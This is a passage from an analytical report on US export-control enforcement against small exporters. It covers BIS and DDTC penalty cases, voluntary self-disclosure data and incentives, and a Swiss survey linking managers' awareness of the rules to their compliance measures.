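This evasion by a small firm fits the calculating model quite well. The immediate sale was worth only about $34,000, but the distributor was offering access to a large market. The refusal to fake the invoice is harder to explain that way. Somebody at Luminultra was willing to hide the destination but not the price, perhaps because a false invoice felt more like fraud.

The penalty was 4% to 6% of Luminultra's annual revenue, which BIS put at $12–19 million. The company must also undergo three annual audits and train every employee, and it could lose its export privileges for three years if it breaks the terms.

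Some firms that knowingly broke the rules received lighter penalties. Unicat sold catalysts that it knew were going to Iran, and its penalty equaled the value of the sale, with credit for what it paid OFAC. M&M Wireless made false statements to undervalue its exports and broke record-keeping rules 90 times. It received a fully suspended three-year denial order and had to complete training, but paid no fine. BIS reserves settlements without a fine for less serious cases, so it presumably considered the exports themselves fairly harmless.

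An older case suggests how much disclosing or concealing a violation can affect the penalty. In 2003, Bio Check of Burlingame, California, agreed to pay $22,500 for shipping medical test kits to Iran through freight companies in the United Arab Emirates and Italy, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. It had also paid OFAC $32,000. The goods and the route resembled Luminultra's, but Bio Check had disclosed the shipments itself. The comparison is rough because Congress has since replaced the law that set the penalties.

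### Firms that misread or missed a rule

Integra, which makes radio-frequency electronics in California, knew that it was selling transistors to Russian customers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it did not know that it needed a license, because nobody at the company regularly checked for changes in the regulations. When Integra learned of the requirement, it stopped shipping, disclosed the sales and cooperated. BIS imposed a $3.3 million penalty, just under half the value of the exports, and suspended $1.5 million of it.

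Andritz, which sent paper-mill parts to Russia through a German affiliate, also disclosed voluntarily and paid exactly half the transaction value. Both figures match the ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case, so BIS seems to have followed its formula closely. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, paid much less than the formula allows. It sent 74 shipments of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List, and BIS reduced the penalty because GlobalFoundries disclosed the shipments and cooperated fully, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS Releases New Edition Of "Don't Let This Happen To You!"* (2024).

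All three firms known to have disclosed paid half the value or less. This may partly reflect the kind of firm that discloses, since a company that has made an honest mistake has less to hide. But the difference is large enough that a small exporter reading these cases would reasonably conclude that reporting a mistake leads to a smaller penalty.

Seven of the 11 settlements involved only unlisted EAR99 items, so the problem was the destination or the buyer. For our sensor company, the plain oven probe could therefore be riskier to sell than the gravity meter, because everyone knows the meter might be sensitive, but the probe may go to a distributor without anyone asking who wants it.

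Misreading the rules can also be very expensive. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. It had first shipped the machines to South Korea for assembly and testing. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the company's trade specialists thought this work "substantially transformed" the machines and so made them Korean. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. BIS called the penalty the statutory maximum.

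Applied Materials had moved the work to Korea to avoid losing business after SMIC's listing, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), so confusion was not the only reason for its violations. Still, the company applied the wrong test for over a year despite having a whole department for trade rules, and a manager at a small firm could easily make the same mistake. In another 2026 case, the German engineering group Bosch paid about $36 million, and BIS criticized it because its small US export-control team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a new rule.

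The Applied Materials penalty is the second largest BIS has ever imposed in a case of its own, but it was about 1% of the company's annual revenue of more than $25 billion. Luminultra's penalty was much smaller but amounted to a larger share of its annual revenue.

### What happened to small firms afterward

A small firm that settles may end up paying nothing. KPMG (2026) describes an April 2026 settlement with Coastal, which sold about $400,000 of cleaning brushes to two listed Chinese companies through distributors. Coastal had no formal compliance program and told BIS it didn't know it needed a license. It stopped the sales when BIS told it about the rule. BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty, more than four times the value of the sales, but suspended all of it for a year. If Coastal commits no more violations in that time, it will owe nothing.

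Coastal's behavior supports the view that many small firms break rules because they do not know them. It changed what it sold after BIS contacted it, about two years before it settled. The prospect of a fine may have helped prompt the change, but a letter in 2021 might have prevented all 18 violations.

A suspended penalty also avoids part of Shavell's problem, that a firm cannot lose more than it has. Whether or not Coastal can pay $1.7 million, it has a strong reason to comply for a year. The suspension gives it much less reason to comply in the second year.

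USGoBuy, an Oregon company, responded less well after BIS accused it of exporting riflescopes to China and the United Arab Emirates without licenses. According to Diaz Trade Law, USGoBuy accepted a denial order, which BIS suspended on conditions. An audit then found that the company's compliance program was still seriously deficient. The company had failed to make 176 export filings and had not kept adequate records. BIS activated the order, which took away the company's export privileges for three years.

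As in Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, BIS began with a mild response and moved to a harsh one when the firm did not improve. It could do so only because the settlement let it see what was happening inside the company. BIS has no such access to the many small exporters it has never investigated, or to most firms that receive a warning letter.

BIS sometimes starts with severe measures. In 2022, it issued orders denying export privileges to several small 3D-printing firms over technical drawings they had sent abroad. A firm that makes parts from customers' drawings may be exporting each time it sends one to a foreign workshop for a quote, so losing export privileges may prevent it from doing business in its usual way.

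DDTC has also signed consent agreements with small firms, including Torrey Pines Logic, Darling Industries and Bright Lights USA. The maximum ITAR penalty is about $1.2 million per violation, more than three times the fixed sum under the EAR. The penalty for a single violation could therefore take everything our sensor company has. The compliance measures in a consent agreement may then do more to change a small firm's conduct than a larger fine it could not pay.

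### Whether deterrence has returned

BIS claims in its annual report that it is "restoring the power of deterrence". It cites increases in civil penalties from $10 million in calendar year 2024 to $108 million in 2025, in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution from $6 million to $216 million, and in indictments from 112 to 162. Torres Trade Law reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has argued that too many businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this has "changed dramatically".

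These figures measure what BIS and prosecutors did, not how exporters responded. The increase in penalties also looks smaller when compared with several years rather than just 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that fines were about three times their recent average, according to Newsroom America. The number of indictments, which does not depend on the size of a few companies, rose by 45%.

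BIS's enforcement chief, Peters, seems less sure that deterrence has returned. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that maximum fines are too low to deter violators or create a culture of compliance, and that violators exploit the agency's limited staff. Peters asked for higher maximums. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reports that BIS also wants to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten.

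The harshest criticism came from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which spent over a year investigating why US-made chips kept turning up in Russian weapons and published a majority staff report in December 2024. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* summarizes the report's conclusion that enforcement was "inadequate at every level". The staff blamed stagnant funding, computer systems from 2006 and too few end-use checks. They also thought that BIS's fines were too small and that it relied too much on voluntary cooperation, since it let chip companies design their own compliance programs.

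The subcommittee also complained that BIS had never punished a company for ignoring a "high probability" of a violation. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a firm can "know" that its goods will be diverted if the warning signs are strong enough. BIS used that standard against Cadence in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university through a front company. According to Mondaq, the case shows that a customer's written assurances are not enough to overcome red flags. A distributor's signed promise of civilian use would therefore give our sensor company little protection.

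Congress has since given BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026, and BIS has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier. More investigators should raise the chance of detection. For small firms that could not pay a larger fine anyway, the theory suggests this will matter more than raising the maximum.

Other critics worry about the burden on firms that are trying to comply. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) warns that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026), also from CSIS, proposes steps to keep the burden manageable as BIS engages less with industry. After the Applied Materials settlement, the law firm ArentFox Schiff said the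 case left significant questions about how companies should treat goods assembled abroad.

BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. Answering inquiries only helps people who already know they have a question. Coastal would not have called about a license it had never heard of. The increase might mean that the rules have become more confusing.

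These two criticisms are compatible, since BIS could be too weak to catch deliberate evaders and also too hard on firms that make honest mistakes. The cases give some support to each view. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes equipment for producing can tops, sold controlled goods to a Russian customer from March 2023 to March 2025 (Global Sanctions, *BIS reaches settlement agreement with Container Manufacturing Ltd over unlawful exports*, 2026). It agreed to pay $1 million, but the sales had gone on for two years. Coastal's sales lasted three years, and both Coastal and BIS might have been better off if someone had explained the rule to the company at the start.

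### Why the cases cannot show how other firms behave

Published cases are a poor sample of exporters. BIS has to notice a violation, decide that it deserves more than a warning letter, and reach a settlement before the case is published, and each step favors some kinds of violation over others.

Published cases may give a misleading picture of how common deliberate evasion is. Suppose that 1,000 small exporters break the rules in a year, 950 unknowingly and 50 deliberately. If BIS publishes cases against one in ten of the deliberate violators, because it treats them as more serious, and one in 500 of the others, it will publish about five deliberate cases and two unknowing ones. Deliberate violations would then make up about 70% of published cases but only 5% of all violations. These numbers are invented, but nobody has the real ones, and different assumptions could reverse the result. For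 example, if evaders are good at hiding, they will be underrepresented in the published cases.

The evaders who appear in published cases are probably the careless ones. Luminultra's staff wrote in emails that the order was for Iran. A company that arranged the same sale by telephone and never named Iran in writing would have been harder to catch and harder to charge with a knowing violation.

Enforcement priorities also shape the sample. Almost every case in a wave of settlements in early 2026 involved sales to SMIC, according to Kharon (2026), a company that sells risk data. BIS was evidently investigating SMIC's suppliers, but they may not have broken the rules more often than firms selling other goods, such as drone parts, to other buyers. The large share of EAR99 cases might mean that firms are careless with unlisted goods, or that BIS has been concentrating on Russia and the Entity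 List, where unlisted goods often need a license.

The published cases leave out the firms that matter most to the claim about deterrence. If an owner reads about Luminultra and turns down an order from Dubai, there is no violation and no case. The same is true if the owner reads about Coastal and stops selling to China, even to customers the firm could legally supply. If the owner reads about both and only tells staff to be more careful in their emails, there is no case unless BIS finds out.

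A rise in the number of cases is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that BIS is catching more violations, that firms are committing more, or that more firms are reporting themselves. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare similar firms that did and did not hear about a penalty, as Thornton and colleagues tried to do for environmental cases, and then check what the firms shipped. Trade data could show whether other brush makers stopped selling to SMIC after Coastal settled, but not whether they had begun to comply, left the market, or started using a distributor that asks fewer questions.

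## Self-disclosure data: who reports and what happens to them

Most firms that report their own violations receive a letter and never appear in a published case. Disclosure counts therefore include many ordinary mistakes that published settlements leave out, but they cover only firms that noticed a violation and chose to report it.

### How a firm reports itself

Suppose the operations manager at our sensor company learns that it shipped a $50,000 gravity meter without the license it needed. If the meter falls under the EAR, the company has to judge how serious the violation is, because since June 2022 BIS has handled disclosures of minor and more serious violations on separate tracks. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS treats a violation as minor if it comes from an honest misreading of the rules or a mistake in filling out a form. The examples on BIS's disclosure page are milder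 than a missing license. They include small errors in export filings, records lost in a flood, and use of the wrong license exception when another would have applied.

A company that decides a violation is minor can email BIS a short account of what happened, why it was not significant and how the company responded. It can also combine several small violations in one quarterly report. BIS often replies well within the 60 days it promises. Jonathan Poling, a trade lawyer and former Justice Department official, had seen warning letters arrive within a week, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain*.

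BIS assigns an agent and a lawyer to any disclosed violation that may be significant. It also recommends that the firm review up to five years of exports for similar problems. In a company where one person handles the export paperwork, that review could take much longer than writing the disclosure. Until January 2024, BIS expected the same review for minor violations.

BIS has also made it riskier for firms not to disclose violations. In April 2023, it announced that deliberately not disclosing a significant violation would count as an aggravating factor, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy*. Before that, a firm that didn't disclose only lost the credit for disclosing. BIS wrote these policies into the EAR in September 2024.

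A firm may also need to disclose a violation so that it can keep serving its customer. Once the sensor company knows that it exported the meter unlawfully, it cannot service or repair the meter without BIS's permission, which it can request along with its disclosure. If the customer asks for a recalibration, the company has to refuse, tell BIS about the export, or commit another violation.

If the meter falls under the ITAR, the company reports to DDTC instead. DDTC asks who committed the violation, what they did, when, where, why and how it happened, and what the company has done to prevent another. Firms used to send this by mail or email, but DDTC has developed an electronic form, which the State Department's *Disclosure of Violations of the Arms Export Control Act* (2026) estimates will take 10 hours to complete. DDTC treats failure to report as an adverse factor. If it refers a case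 to the Justice Department, it tells prosecutors that the firm came forward, but they do not have to give that any weight.

The operations manager cannot make a disclosure alone. According to a guide from NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, if management does not support the disclosure, officials will treat the person who reports as a whistleblower and give the company no credit. In a small firm, the person who has to agree may be the owner who approved the shipment.

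### How many disclosures the agencies receive

DDTC's figures are the more complete. GAO obtained nine years of them, along with the number of consent agreements and the penalties.

| Fiscal year | Voluntary disclosures | Directed disclosures | Consent agreements | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,936 | 76 | 3 | $41.0 million |
| 2014 | 1,334 | 59 | 2 | $30.0 million |
| 2015 | 1,066 | 54 | 0 | – |
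| 2016 | 929 | 56 | 2 | $0.1 million |
| 2017 | 784 | 44 | 2 | $0.6 million |
| 2018 | 641 | 60 | 1 | $30.0 million |
| 2019 | 654 | 57 | 2 | $13.4 million |
| 2020 | 602 | 40 | 2 | $11.0 million |
| 2021 | 601 | 59 | 2 | $19.6 million |
| Total | 8,547 | 505 | 16 | $145.7 million |

Voluntary disclosures fell by 69% over the period, and GAO does not explain why. One likely cause is a reform in which the government began moving less sensitive military items from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List in October 2013, the start of fiscal 2014. After an item moved, firms reported violations involving it to BIS. The largest fall came in fiscal 2014, which fits this explanation.

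DDTC received 1,335 fewer disclosures in 2021 than in 2013, a drop more than three times the 400 or so that BIS receives in a year. If firms had simply sent those reports to BIS instead, its numbers should have risen sharply. Some of the conduct once reported may no longer be a violation, because the EAR often requires no license where the ITAR did. Firms may also have become more careful, or less willing to report.

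Directed disclosures, which start from information DDTC gets elsewhere, weakly suggest that firms became less willing to disclose violations voluntarily. They fell by only 22%, from 76 to 59, and had already reached 59 in fiscal 2014. If firms were committing far fewer ITAR violations, DDTC should also have heard about far fewer from other sources. However, the numbers are small, and they depend on how many tips DDTC receives and has time to follow up.

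BIS's own total is harder to determine. Matthew Axelrod, who ran its export enforcement from December 2021, said in 2022 that BIS had historically received about 400 disclosures a year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Hoping New Enforcement Policies Clear Case 'Backlog,' Official Says*. But the estimates BIS publishes under federal paperwork rules vary widely. The Commerce Department expected 67 respondents a year in 2004. BIS expected 488 in 2013 and gave the same figure in 2020, which suggests that nobody had updated it. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* (2023) then put the number at 180, less than half of what Axelrod had reported a few months earlier.

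There are no firm counts of disclosures for 2025 or 2026. The account of enforcement in BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists warning letters, seizures and settlements, but not the number of disclosures. In *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), BIS expects 660 reports a year, but that figure includes tips about other people's violations, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 180. The State Department expects about 600 disclosures a year to DDTC, almost exactly the number received in fiscal 2021, so the decline seems to have stopped.

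These totals are tiny compared with the volume of trade. In *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, Axelrod (2024) said there were more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021 and that BIS had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to police them. If one export in 1,000 broke a rule, there would have been more than 32,000 violations that year. A disclosure can cover many shipments, so 400 disclosures might cover a fair share of these violations, but firms could also be failing to report most of them.

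The State Department's notice also gives 14,500 as the number of possible respondents, apparently everyone who might have something to report. With 600 disclosures a year, at least 96% of them report nothing in a given year. Disclosures can therefore make up 94% of DDTC's cases, as found earlier, even if most violators don't report their violations.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the chance of detection. DDTC learned of about 66 possible violations a year from directed disclosures and end-use check referrals combined. If a quarter of the 14,500 commit a violation each year, the chance that DDTC hears about a given violation from someone other than the violator is just under 2%. That share is a guess, and if it is only one in 20, the chance rises to about 9%.

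### What happens to firms that report

Few disclosures lead to a penalty. Of the roughly 400 that BIS received in 2021, three led to administrative action and none to criminal action, according to Axelrod. The rest ended in warning or no-action letters.

An older set of figures on how BIS treated disclosures came out of a public disagreement. In 2006, Clif Burns of the Export Law Blog advised firms to think hard about whether BIS would find a violation anyway before reporting it. BIS had just penalized a company called EP MedSystems, partly because its preliminary and final disclosures differed. Wendy Wysong, a senior BIS official, published the figures in a trade magazine in response to Burns.

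| Year | Filed | Resolved | No violation found | Warning letter | Administrative sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 78 | 63 | 18 | 37 | 8 |
| 2005 | 148 | 98 | 44 | 52 | 2 |
| 2006 | 141 | 47 | 23 | 24 | 0 |

BIS sanctioned 10 of the 208 firms whose disclosures it had resolved, or about 5%, and found no violation in 41% of the resolved disclosures. Burns noted that another 159 disclosures were still open, and those probably included some of the most serious. A second table in Wysong's article shows that BIS resolved 58 disclosure cases administratively in the same three years, which Burns could not reconcile with the 10 sanctions. The tables may count cases in different years, since BIS could have settled a 2002 disclosure in 2005.

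DDTC received 8,547 disclosures and reached 16 consent agreements, or about one for every 534 disclosures. This ratio may overstate the risk to a firm that reports voluntarily, because some of the agreements may have followed directed disclosures. But a large contractor can file dozens of disclosures before DDTC settles them all in one agreement, so the risk per firm is higher than the risk per disclosure.

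The few agreements DDTC reaches are demanding. The average penalty was about $9 million, and 13 of the 16 agreements required an external audit. Penalties were small in only two years, totaling $100,000 in 2016 and $600,000 in 2017, with two agreements in each year. DDTC chose not to bar the firm from ITAR trade in 15 of the 16 cases. In the other, the firm was already under a ban from 2010, and DDTC made an exception for specific activities.

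Prosecutions under the arms export law are more common than civil penalties. The Justice Department brought 285 criminal cases against 417 defendants in the same nine years. GAO does not show how many defendants had reported themselves, but most were probably smugglers rather than firms that had filed disclosures with DDTC.

The share of BIS disclosures that ended in a sanction seems to have fallen from about 5% in the mid-2000s to under 1% in 2021. But serious cases take years to settle, and Axelrod spoke of a backlog of cases waiting with BIS's lawyers, so some firms that disclosed in 2021 may have been fined since.

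### Whether reporting is worth it for a small firm

Burns's advice in 2006 was essentially the economic model's condition for self-reporting, which is that a firm reports only if reporting costs less than the chance of detection times the sanction. We can use the disclosure figures to put rough numbers on this condition.

BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* puts the cost of filing at only $370, for 10 hours of work at $37 an hour. This excludes legal fees. A firm that has never dealt with BIS will probably want a lawyer to investigate the problem and draft the disclosure. Suppose this costs the sensor company $30,000.

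The table applies these costs to the $50,000 gravity meter under these assumptions. For a minor violation, a firm that discloses has a 0.75% chance of a $25,000 fine, as the 2021 figures suggest, and a firm caught after staying silent pays the full $50,000. For a significant violation, a firm that discloses always pays $25,000, and a firm that deliberately stays silent and is caught pays the legal maximum.

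| | Minor violation | Significant violation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time to disclose | $370 | $370 |
| Expected fine after disclosing | $190 | $25,000 |
| Fine if silent and caught | $50,000 | $374,000 |
| Disclosing is cheaper without a lawyer if the chance of detection is above | 1% | 7% |
| Disclosing is cheaper with a $30,000 lawyer if the chance of detection is above | 61% | 15% |

At a 2% chance of detection, the company would report the minor violation if it could do so without a lawyer. If it needed a lawyer, it would report only if it were fairly sure that BIS was about to find out. The economic model predicted that calculating firms would report minor violations because BIS promises nothing worse than a letter, but for a small firm the lawyer may cost more than any likely fine.

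The table also overstates the benefit of disclosure, because BIS sends letters to many of the firms it catches instead of penalizing them. If only one in ten silent violators that were caught had to pay the $50,000, reporting a minor violation without a lawyer would make sense only if the chance of detection were above 11%.

Penalizing silence should make more difference in serious cases. If BIS fined a silent firm $50,000 for the significant violation, the firm would need to face a 51% chance of detection for disclosure to be worthwhile, even without hiring a lawyer. With the maximum fine of $374,000, that threshold falls to 7%. But the larger fine encourages disclosure only if the owner knows about the policy and the firm could pay the fine.

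The short form for minor violations might help small firms most, since it makes disclosure cheap enough to do on their own. BIS had earlier told the White House budget office that there was "no way to minimize the burden" on small businesses, because the seriousness of a violation does not depend on the size of the firm. It later reduced what it asks of firms with minor violations. Reid Whitten, a trade lawyer, thought dropping the automatic five-year review could lead to more disclosures, because the cost of that review had discouraged some businesses from talking to BIS.

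Lawyers may not let their clients use the short form so casually. Poling doubted that the form would change much about how practitioners work, because the risk of getting it wrong was too great. If a company calls its violation minor and BIS disagrees, BIS already has the company's written account of it. Don Pearce, a former BIS agent, added that what counts as minor depends on the firm, since a single transaction can decide whether a mom-and-pop shop makes a profit.

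None of this shows that small firms reason this way. Whether the chance of detection is 1% or 90%, an owner's decision can depend on whether they feel obliged to report a violation and whether they have heard of voluntary disclosure.

### Why serious disclosures increased

BIS officials have cited the growth in disclosures as evidence that their policies work. In April 2023, ten months after BIS introduced the two tracks, Axelrod said that the agency was resolving minor cases faster but had not yet seen a change in the number of disclosures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*.

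Axelrod and BIS then reported three different increases during 2024. In January, Axelrod announced that serious disclosures had risen by 80% in the past year. In September, BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reported a rise of nearly 30%, comparing the 12 months after its new policies with the 12 months before. By December, Axelrod put the increase at nearly 70%, comparing 18-month periods instead.

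These figures may all be correct, since BIS announced several policies between 2022 and 2024 and each comparison could start from a different one. But none of them comes with the underlying counts, so an 80% increase could mean a rise from 10 serious disclosures to 18, or from 100 to 180.

There are at least four possible reasons for an increase, and each should have left other traces.

| Explanation | What else should have happened | What BIS reported |
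|---|---|---|
| Firms became more honest | Minor disclosures rise as well | No change in the total by April 2023 |
| Firms broke the rules more often | Tips from others rise as well | Useful tips rose by nearly 20% |
| Firms became more afraid of silence | Serious disclosures rise mostly after April 2023 | Probably true, but the periods are unclear |
| BIS classified more cases as serious | The total stays flat while the serious share grows | No later total to compare |

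Fear of enforcement probably accounts for part of the rise in disclosures. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate a record $300 million and, the same month, made a firm's decision not to disclose a violation an aggravating factor. Pearce read the increase in serious disclosures as a sign that companies were less willing to take risks. More tips should also encourage disclosure, because a firm is more likely to be caught if a competitor might report it.

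But there were also more rules to break after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which led to broad new controls. BIS also added hundreds of parties to the Entity List over the next three years. Integra, the California firm that kept selling transistors to Russia, for example, had nothing to disclose until the rules changed.

The way BIS classified disclosures could also have affected how many counted as significant. BIS only began sorting disclosures into two tracks in June 2022, so it presumably had to decide retroactively which earlier ones would have counted as significant. Its agents also had a new reason to find cases significant, because BIS had started measuring how much of their work involved high-priority technology, buyers and uses.

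Pearce also said that few large organizations "roll the dice" by not disclosing. If so, a policy of punishing nondisclosure could have done little to change what large firms do, and the extra disclosures would have come mainly from smaller firms, or from large firms that had more violations to report. BIS could settle this by publishing the number of disclosures by firm size.

### Penalties despite disclosure

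In 2026, BIS imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, even though Exyte had disclosed the violations itself. Its Shanghai subsidiary had helped supply 884 items, in some cases through local distributors, to the Beijing arm of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The items included flowmeters and pressure transmitters. All were EAR99 and similar to our sensor company's oven probe. Staff knew that SMIC would use them but did not realize that a sale between two companies inside China could need a US license.

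The penalty was about 54% of the goods' $2.8 million value, slightly above the 50% that is normally the maximum base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case. Edwards put the legal maximum at over $5 million, more than three times the penalty, and concluded that disclosing had helped. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke called the outcome unusual and asked whether BIS was moving away from its traditional leniency. It warned that if BIS punishes disclosures more often, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally.

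The Exyte case alone cannot show that BIS has changed course. Under the previous administration, BIS also penalized Integra and GlobalFoundries after they disclosed violations. All three cases involved chips or electronics going to Russia or to a listed Chinese company, which suggests that the risk depends heavily on the destination. A small exporter could expect a letter rather than a penalty for a faulty filing on a shipment to Germany, but not for a sale to SMIC. Peters, who now runs export enforcement at BIS, cited Exyte to Congress as an example of significant penalties, but the written testimony does not mention that the company had reported itself.

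Disclosing to BIS also does little to protect a firm from prosecution. Under a policy it adopted in March 2026, the Justice Department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its violation to the department, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that reports only to BIS generally gets no credit under this policy, according to Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

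Bosch was the first company to benefit from the policy in a national security case. Two of its German subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software without the required licenses. Bosch told the Justice Department before finishing its own investigation. Prosecutors declined to charge Bosch, but it had to give up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counted toward its $36 million BIS penalty. To show that it had fixed the problem, Bosch added 66 people to its trade compliance staff, more than twice as many as our sensor company employs.

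The network equipment maker Extreme Networks received a less favorable outcome in October 2026. It had sold equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer and disclosed the sales only when press coverage was imminent. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), that timing ruled out a declination. The company still avoided prosecution because it had investigated in good faith and cooperated, but it paid about $976,000.

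Declinations were also rare under the previous policy. In April 2025, the department declined to charge Universities Space Research Association, a nonprofit. That was only the second publicly acknowledged declination since a March 2024 update, according to Steptoe's *Raising the Roof*. Two months later, the department announced another, for a private equity firm that had disclosed illegal exports to Iran and Venezuela by a company it had bought, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

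These cases offer little guidance to a 30-person company. If its mistake was honest, it has probably committed no crime, and contacting prosecutors would add legal fees and perhaps attract an investigation. If a salesperson knew the sale was illegal, the company may need to tell the Justice Department quickly, before it can be sure what happened. It would need good legal advice to know which situation it was in.

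### What firms do after they disclose

A disclosure is more useful to the government if the firm then complies. Export agencies have published no figures on how often firms do, but researchers have studied a similar program at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Audit Policy reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities that used the policy with those that did not. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement. This fits the economic model, since such facilities had reason to expect the EPA to look at them again. It also suggests that many disclosures are not entirely voluntary.

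Even so, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these firms, which the improvement appears to have justified.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), also by Short and Toffel, examined which facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to self-regulate. Facilities were more likely to keep them if regulators watched closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

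Most small exporters get no such monitoring, so the EPA studies give less reason to expect improvement from them than from factories that inspectors visit regularly. Some will improve anyway, as Coastal did after BIS told it about the rule.

To repeat these studies for export controls, a researcher would need to know which firms disclosed, when, and what happened to them later. BIS generally keeps disclosures confidential and has said it does not intend to publish the results for statistical purposes. DDTC has trouble analyzing even its own records. When GAO asked how many disclosures involved defense services, such as military training, officials could not say without reviewing hundreds or possibly thousands of cases by hand.

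BIS has sometimes described disclosures from a single group, as in its August 2024 note on trends in university disclosures (reported in Dale 2024). A similar note on small firms would be more useful here than another figure for the percentage increase in disclosures. DDTC's 600 disclosures a year could come from 100 large contractors that each report six times, or from 600 small firms that each report once. In the first case, small firms would hardly be using the system, and the low share of disclosures that end in penalties would mostly reflect how DDTC treats its largest and best-advised exporters.

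## Surveys of firms: awareness, cost and leaving the market

Enforcement cases and disclosures cover only firms that came to an agency's attention. Surveys can also reach firms that have never broken a rule, that broke one without noticing, or that stopped exporting years ago. Researchers have asked such firms what they know about export controls, what compliance costs them and which sales they have given up.

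### What managers know

Some of the best evidence on small firms' knowledge comes from Switzerland. In early 2017, researchers sent an online questionnaire to 1,354 firms with fewer than 500 employees, and 289 replied. The firms that replied had an average of 72 employees, and in 57% of them the owner or managing director answered the questions.

The researchers wanted to know whether firms take more precautions when the rules are more likely to affect them. To measure exposure, they asked each firm's manager 63 factual questions about its goods, customers and destinations, based mainly on the Swiss government's checklist of red flags. The manager did not have to know which answers mattered. Firms with at least one red flag were classed as exposed, and 54% met that threshold.

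To measure managers' knowledge, the researchers asked them to judge seven statements about the rules. The two false statements were that trade controls only affect companies dealing in weapons and that US trade-control law never applies to Swiss companies. The researchers rated only 28% of firms as having high awareness.

Finally, they counted how many of ten recommended compliance measures each firm had. These included checking goods against the control lists, screening customers, training staff and appointing a compliance officer. The table shows the percentage of firms with at least one measure.

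| | Low awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 37% | 43% |
| Exposed | 61% | 81% |

The researchers then ran a regression on the number of measures, allowing for differences in size, age, sector, foreign business and several other characteristics. The part that matters here is:

measures = 0.327 × exposed + 0.059 × awareness + 0.253 × exposed × awareness + other terms

"Exposed" is 1 for exposed firms and 0 for the rest, and awareness is the number of correct answers out of seven. Exposed firms had larger compliance programs than unexposed firms only where managers knew the rules. If the manager got every answer wrong, the difference was only about 0.3 measures, which could easily be chance. If the manager got all seven right, it was 0.327 + 7 × 0.253, or about 2.1 measures. Awareness made almost no difference in unexposed firms.

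This is roughly what we would expect if ignorance is a large part of the problem. A manager at our sensor company who thinks export controls cover only weapons has no reason to check whether the gravity meter is on a control list. A manager who knows the rules will check, and may also realize that a firm selling only to local bakeries doesn't need a compliance officer.

Firms that sold only to other businesses had about 0.8 fewer compliance measures than similar firms that sold only to consumers. The researchers had expected the opposite, because big customers might insist on larger programs. Perhaps the customers were already doing the checks, or the small firms assumed they were. A customer's checks would not help if our sensor company emailed its own drawings to a foreign workshop.

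These results call for caution because the researchers surveyed each firm only once, so they could not see whether programs grew after managers learned the rules. The compliance measures could also have raised awareness, since one of the ten is staff training, which presumably teaches managers something. Several of the true statements in the quiz also describe checks that are among the ten measures, so the quiz would be easier for managers whose firms already ran those checks. But if that were the whole explanation, awareness and compliance measures should also have been correlated in unexposed firms, and they hardly were.

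A bigger problem is that the survey counted programs rather than observing what firms did. A firm that ticked all ten boxes could still have complied only on paper, and a small firm with no formal program may have refused suspicious orders because the owner knew every customer. The firms also reported on their own compliance, and those that cared about trade controls may have been more likely to reply. Swiss firms may also differ from American ones.

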